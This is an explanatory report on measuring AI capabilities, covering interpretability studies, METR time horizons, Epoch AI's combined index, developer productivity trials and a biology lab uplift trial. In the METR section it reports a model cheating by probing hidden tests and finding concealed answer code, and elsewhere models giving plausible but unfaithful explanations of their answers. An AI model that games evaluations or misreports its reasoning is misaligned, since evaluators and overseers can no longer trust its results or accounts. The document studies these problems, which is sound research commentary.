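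Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict the paths of planets from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. To get indirect evidence about what the model had learned, they trained it further on new tasks and looked at how it generalised, without examining its activations.

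Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. If the model had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best matched its predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula from each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

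For comparison, another system received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the original model had to infer the masses from the planets' movements, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But the original model could work out the distances from the positions it received, and three of the five formulas did not include distance. It had learned to predict orbits very well without learning the law that produced them.

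Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in Othello. They took models that had learned the game and trained them on new tasks in which the correct output depended only on the board. A model that relied on an internal board should have treated two move sequences alike if they led to the same position. A transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 out of 1 on this measure, no better than one that had never seen a game (0.708). When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because Othello-GPT can use a nearly complete board to predict legal moves even if similar models do not rely on the board when they learn something else.

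### Does an unexpected method mean that the ability is missing?

If Llama correctly answers 95% of a fair sample of subtraction problems, it can do that kind of subtraction, whatever method it uses. People also use memorised facts and rules of thumb in mental arithmetic. Knowing the method helps predict performance on problems outside the sample. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with twelve-digit numbers, so someone who knows about the bag of heuristics should be much less willing to assume that the model can subtract those without a calculator or written working. It might still manage with either.

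A method can also be strange and completely general. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a tiny transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that it did this by turning each number into an angle on a circle and combining the rotations. For every possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, its score was approximately

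$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ took the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each $\alpha_k$ is a constant. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one value of $k$, some wrong answers would come very close, at 0.998, but the five together make the correct answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues found that the model did no better than chance without the five frequencies that correspond to these values, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95%. Schools don't teach this method of addition, but it gives the right answer for nearly all of the 12,769 possible pairs, including those not in the training data.

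Finding an unexpected mechanism in a model is therefore a reason to test the model on problems where that mechanism should fail, and to change the claim about its ability only if the model does fail. Vafa and colleagues' results show that such tests can be informative, since the models that relied more on the Othello board also learned new tasks about the board better. The orbit model's failure to predict forces rules out the claim that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation in a form it could readily apply. Another network can still learn the law, as an earlier one with Newton's laws of motion built in did.

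### Gradual progress before a sudden rise

The tiny transformer trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of them right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who tested the model shortly before the rise would have concluded that it could only memorise.

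Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished model to look for progress earlier in training. At each stage, they measured how well the model did with only the five important frequencies, which isolated the rotation method, and how well it did with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy rose.

They concluded that training had three phases. The model first memorised its examples, and then the rotation method gradually formed alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a part of training that keeps the weights small, removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy rose suddenly only in this last phase, so for some time the model contained a working general method that its answers did not reveal.

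In principle, measures like these could warn developers that a large model is about to acquire an ability. But Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after they had trained the model, found out how it worked and identified the five frequencies, which they then used to analyze earlier stages of training. A developer who wants advance warning of a dangerous ability doesn't yet have a finished mechanism to study. A measure based on an older model could also miss the ability if a new model acquires it in a different way.

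It is also unclear how often large models learn in this way. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers have observed grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks. Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia at different stages of training and found that its arithmetic rules developed gradually from the earliest stage at which it was good at arithmetic. They found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method. There is a separate dispute about whether large models' abilities appear suddenly at all.

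### How much of a model can researchers explain?

Nanda and colleagues could test their explanation on every possible input, which is impossible with a language model. Nikankin and colleagues studied only short arithmetic problems, and found the relevant parts of the model using problems it had answered correctly. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among its successes. An explanation that covers most of a model's ordinary answers can still miss a mechanism the model uses only in unusual situations, and those situations matter most in tests for dangerous abilities.

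Researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would let them explain far more. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large collection, each ideally with one meaning. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples, so it might find things researchers had not thought to look for.

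The results have been disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes, which take little compute, at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks, though it did not rule out that they were useful elsewhere. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

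These results make it risky to treat a list of features as an inventory of what a model knows, and especially to infer that an ability is absent because no feature for it turned up. They are less of a problem for the rhyming experiment because Lindsey and colleagues, who used a related kind of feature, also changed those features and got the endings they predicted. The negative results do not affect linear probes, which did well in the Google DeepMind comparison, but a probe can find only what researchers trained it to find.

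### Is written reasoning a window into the model?

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its activations, but it is also an output and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that the structure of a prompt could bias a model towards wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and that the model could then write a plausible justification. If the correct option in every example in the prompt was A, a model might choose A again and give other reasons for the choice.

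Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, an explanation it had probably learned from text written by people. Someone who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about how the model added the numbers.

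Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation that it cannot do without writing out the steps. Researchers can test whether it does by altering or cutting the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Specific details in the reasoning can also be informative, such as the parameter in GPT-5.2's reasoning that pointed to contamination in SWE-bench Verified. The absence of such a detail would be much weaker evidence that a model had never seen the solution.

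### Internal evidence in 2026

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding what a model is ready to say but has not written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) names it after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how a pattern of activity affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and then identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to the contents of a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest remains automatic.

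The lens could reveal intermediate steps that are missing from a model's written reasoning, and it does not need a separate set of labelled examples for each concept. It is also based on causal effects, while a probe detects only correlations. But it is designed to find what a model could put into words, and according to the paper on the lens, most of the model's processing lies outside this workspace. The lens could easily miss a collection of arithmetic rules like Llama's, so failing to find a concept with it would not prove that the model lacked the corresponding ability.

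Outside researchers have begun to examine the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model and adds that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with one of the report's authors while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful expert criticism but not an independent replication. Since Claude's weights are not public, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude without Anthropic's help.

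Developers have already used internal evidence in safety assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, to see whether the model would still behave well. That experiment was about how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Internal evidence could also add to judgements of ability, such as Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. For example, a probe might show that a model recognised the correct answers to questions it had failed. A probe that found nothing would be less informative, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT showed.

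## How is progress in ability measured over time, and how far can the trends be extended?

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires comparing models released years apart. A single benchmark rarely allows this, because the oldest models score close to zero and the newest close to full marks. Two measures cover a longer span: METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the ECI. Forecasters extrapolate from both, and small choices in how researchers construct the measures make a large difference to the forecasts.

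### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It first finds out how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time the task took someone during quality checks.

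METR then chooses a scaffold for the model on a small practice set and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with each doubling of that time, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

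In January 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the curve predicts that the model succeeds on 65% of 160-minute tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the exponent must equal $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is $320/2^{2.31}$, or about 65 minutes. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half.

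The same model can therefore do tasks of five hours, one hour or ninety seconds, depending on how often it has to succeed. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure the 99% horizon accurately, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### What the number does not mean

A five-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

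A model that succeeds on half of five-hour tasks overall may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when it estimated the model's horizon at the time to be two hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses a model for one kind of work may therefore find it much more or much less reliable than the average suggests.

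The people METR times are also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long to represent ordinary professional work. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. In a real multi-hour task, each step depends on what the previous steps revealed.

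People often share the chart without mentioning these limits. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many who post it imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that software cannot score.

### The doubling time depends on the starting date

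METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the figure for the whole period hardly changed, but shorter periods gave much faster growth. Each row below extends Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes at a different rate:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
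|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

Extending the slowest rate by two years gives tasks of less than two working weeks, and extending the fastest gives tasks of about forty working weeks. Researchers cannot tell from the data which period to use. A long period includes GPT-2, which developers built very differently from current models, while a short one depends on a handful of releases. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but no margin of error for the 89-day figure.

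The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks in January, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Largely as a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR also moved to different testing software, but this made little difference.

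On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at a doubling time of 89 days, it delays the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about a month.

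Extending the trend also requires assuming a shape for it. METR compared a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a particular date, and the exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than the others. It did not use an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because the first half of such a curve looks exponential anyway, so small differences in the early data would produce very different predictions of where growth levels off. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it also means that the trend contains almost no information about when growth will slow. The choice between an exponential and an S-curve may hardly matter over six months, but over three years it could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

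### When the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's ability accurately only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it solves nearly all of them, the fitted success curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the data, and METR has to guess where it would.

This had already begun to happen with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

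The long tasks are also the least well measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that there are fewer of them and that more of their human completion times are guesses. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Cotra works at METR and still thinks its software tasks are among the best available. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

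Cheating made matters worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it found concealed source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

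| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting every run in which a model cheats as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting all these runs as successes credits the model with software skills it may not have. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

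METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published a replacement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued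 to grow exponentially.

Press accounts put the new doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between January's figures of 131 and 89 days, so there is no obvious sign that growth has slowed or sped up again. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different. Newsroom America also misreports the earlier trend, attributing a doubling time of four months to the original chart, when METR's original figure was seven months.

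Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. One was to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though press accounts differ on how METR rated them. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) ran that evaluation in ten business days to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic.

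These results are more useful than those from another long programming task would have been, because a researcher has to decide what is worth testing as well as write the code. They are also harder to interpret, because METR's staff know what they want from an evaluation, and a model given only a written description may have lacked that knowledge. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

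### Combining benchmarks into one score

The ECI doesn't require anyone to time people. Epoch AI assumes that each model $m$ has a single level of ability, $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%. Models at 150 and 170 should score 73% and 95%.

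A program estimates all these abilities and difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose model A scores 90% on one benchmark and model B scores 40% on another. If several other models took both benchmarks and averaged 95% on the first and 30% on the second, then the second is much harder, and B is probably the stronger model. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch AI can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common. Psychologists use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare people who have sat different exams.

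The numbers are arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 10 points to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted scores would stay the same. It therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 15% difference between those numbers does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Gringras and Salahshoor found a gap of about 10 points between published studies and the best available models, which is roughly eight months of progress at that rate. Growth has since stayed close to 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, an average gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

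The index has the faults of the benchmarks it relies on. Contamination or tuning that affects many of these benchmarks will raise the index, and any ability they don't test is left out. A model could also gain points by improving greatly at mathematics and not at all at writing, and a single number would not show the difference. Because the highest-ranked models have almost perfect scores on most benchmarks, a few very hard ones largely determine their position on the index.

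### Does ability have a unit?

The ECI and METR's scale both put models in an order that is probably mostly right. But to say that progress has sped up or doubled, we need a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness lacks this property. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but direct measurements of hardness show that the step from corundum to diamond is several times larger than the step from topaz to corundum. We have no comparable direct measurement of AI ability, so we can't tell how unequal the steps on the ECI or METR's scale are.

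Treating each extra hour of time horizon as an equal gain in ability can give absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, less than three months later, had one of about 12. By that measure, Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than all previous AI research put together. Counting each doubling as an equal gain is far more believable. The step is then a little over one doubling, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. But the data don't prove that going from one minute to two is the same improvement as going from one week to two.

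The ECI's formula determines which gains in ability count as equal. It assumes that, on every benchmark, raising a score from 27% to 50% takes as much extra ability as raising it from 73% to 88%. Other formulas could fit the scores about as well and would space the models slightly differently, but the overall results would barely change.

A more serious difficulty is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Suppose AI progress slowed while new benchmarks measured finer differences between models. The index could distinguish this from steady progress only if every benchmark followed the same assumed curve, and real benchmarks follow it only approximately. A change in test design in 2024 could also have affected both the ECI and METR's horizon, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two independent instruments would be.

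Stretching or squeezing the scale can make any rising curve straight. Claims such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" and "AI ability is growing exponentially" therefore have no clear meaning until someone says which scale they refer to and why its steps are equal.

Other claims don't need equal units. If one company's models take six months to go from 150 to 160 on the ECI and another's take a year, the first company covered that range faster, even if the points on the scale are unequal. A forecaster can also predict when models will complete two-day programming tasks by extending a regular trend, whether or not the trend measures general ability. An employer with eight-hour tasks cares about task length itself. It is also reasonable to say that the horizon on METR's tasks has doubled about every four months, as long as the claim is limited to those tasks.

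### Are the tasks too tidy?

Several critics object to those tasks. Lee observes that real work is often hard to separate from other work, that its goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. METR's tasks lack these features because a program has to score them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon dramatically overestimates the length of research task that AI can do in practice. He relies partly on company data, such as OpenAI's report in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

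METR accepts much of the criticism. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. It also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's programming might manage only minutes of another kind of work.

METR's main reply is that horizons have grown in a similar exponential pattern in the other fields it has examined, though their lengths differ. If so, tidy tasks exaggerate what models can do today but not necessarily how fast they improve. A field whose horizon is an eighth as long would be three doublings behind, which is nine months if horizons double every three months and nearly two years if they double every seven. Naam disputes this too, because he thinks the gap between the charts and real work is growing.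 The fields METR examined mostly had tasks with clear answers, so its reply is weakest for work that depends on judgement.

### Has progress accelerated?

The best evidence for an acceleration around 2024 comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. It first fitted every curve to the early data only, checked the predictions for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than comparing how well the curves match the data used to fit them, because a flexible curve can match past results closely and still predict badly.

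Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A steady doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the acceleration in METR's measure means that the doubling time became shorter. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

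The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Developers may also have concentrated on other kinds of task. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

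The claim that progress has doubled in speed again since late 2025 has less support and comes mainly from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, it was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

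Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the steeper line also depends partly on three models the public can't use. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that the public models alone could also show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

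The public ECI figures fit that reading better than a doubling, since the best score rose at about the same rate after GPT-5 as before. Both results can be true, because Anthropic may have sped up more than the industry as a whole, or its unreleased models may be well ahead of any in the public index. METR adds that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement. METR also notes that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

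The equal-units objection applies here too, because Anthropic's recent models score higher on the scale than its earlier ones, and a point may represent less improvement there. The objection is weaker against a comparison of two companies over the same range of scores. Once Anthropic releases the three models, outsiders can run them on public benchmarks and see how quickly the company moved through scores its competitors have also passed.

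## Do abilities shown on tests carry over to real work?

Work in a company or a laboratory is usually messier than benchmark tasks. The person assigning the work may not know exactly what they want, colleagues may never have written down what a newcomer needs to know, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

A system can pass a test and still fall short at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) mention early evidence of this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Agents (models that use tools to carry out a task on their own) based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a real software change right, but they typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of these changes would have passed a benchmark that only ran the code.

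Tests can also make a system look less useful than it is. A model that can't finish a job may still save someone an hour by finding the right file or writing a first draft, but that help doesn't count on a benchmark where unfinished work is scored as a failure.

### Trials and company records

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the AI. But a trial measures how much AI helps particular people, which depends on their skill with it and the software around it as well as on the model's abilities. Trials are also slow and expensive, so they are usually small, and their results are often about models that companies have since replaced.

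Company records cover far more tasks, all of which somebody wanted done, and can include models that haven't been released to the public. But staff choose which tasks to give the AI instead of assigning them at random, and the company may hire people and buy computers during the same months. The company also decides what to publish.

Counts of output are especially easy to misread. A developer with an AI assistant may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

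### Developers who thought they were faster

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 and paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to take part. They worked on large open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, to which they had contributed for about five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

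METR measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers had predicted a value of −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. On average, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80.

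The 19% slowdown is uncertain, and Dubach, in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, gives its confidence interval as 2% to 39%. The raw difference in times was 34%, which METR corrected because the developers' own estimates suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. METR (2025) considered the evidence that the developers' belief was mistaken stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the interval comes close to zero but is far from a 20% saving.

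The developers' predictions of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged what the AI contributed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which employees say how much faster AI makes them.

Recordings of the developers' screens help explain the lost time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. The slowdown was greater on more familiar tasks. The same tools might well have saved time for someone starting a small project or working on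 unfamiliar code.

The developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take when they could use AI. Some of the extra code may have been useful, but a manager who measured productivity by counting lines would have seen a large improvement even though the tasks were taking longer.

METR measured whether the AI of early 2025 saved these developers time, so the result does not show that the AI was unable to program. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant finds a slowdown plausible for the tools and tasks of that time but worries that people will draw broader conclusions from it.

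### Why METR had to change the experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Dubach gives the totals as 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI had changed task times as follows:

| Developers | Estimated change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

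Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thought that AI had probably saved time, and more than estimated, because of who had refused to take part. Participants had to do some of their tasks without AI, which many developers by then disliked. Some declined to join, and others joined but held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Dubach says 30% to 50% of developers reported holding back tasks for this reason. The second trial also paid less, which may have put more people off.

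Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, gives this explanation some support. It estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all the tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, which suggests that developers could tell, to some extent, where AI would help. But nobody timed the withheld tasks, so it is unknown how much time AI would have saved on them.

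Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer starts three tasks together and finishes them all three hours later, each task has taken three hours, but the developer has averaged one task per hour. A trial that records only each task's time from start to finish would miss this benefit.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method "now unreliable". METR is changing the design and exploring alternatives, such as using software to estimate time savings from the records that coding agents leave. This approach doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the lack of random assignment makes it harder to know how long the work would have taken without AI.

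### Novices in a biology laboratory

High scores on biology tests, like those of OpenAI's o3, raise the worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much o3 and other frontier models helped beginners with real laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety filters were off. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included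 irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main question was how many people would complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

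Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial found no significant difference, but that is not enough evidence to conclude that the models had no effect.

The other results mostly favoured the models. In the group that had the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The group with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers divided the work into. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would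 be. Still, a modest benefit fits the evidence better than no benefit or a very large one.

Several things may explain why such high test scores translated into so little practical help. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, which a beginner is unlikely to notice. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and they can also tell a good answer from a bad one.

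The participants may also not have made full use of the models. Although the models could examine photographs, 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded one. More practice might have helped, but those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

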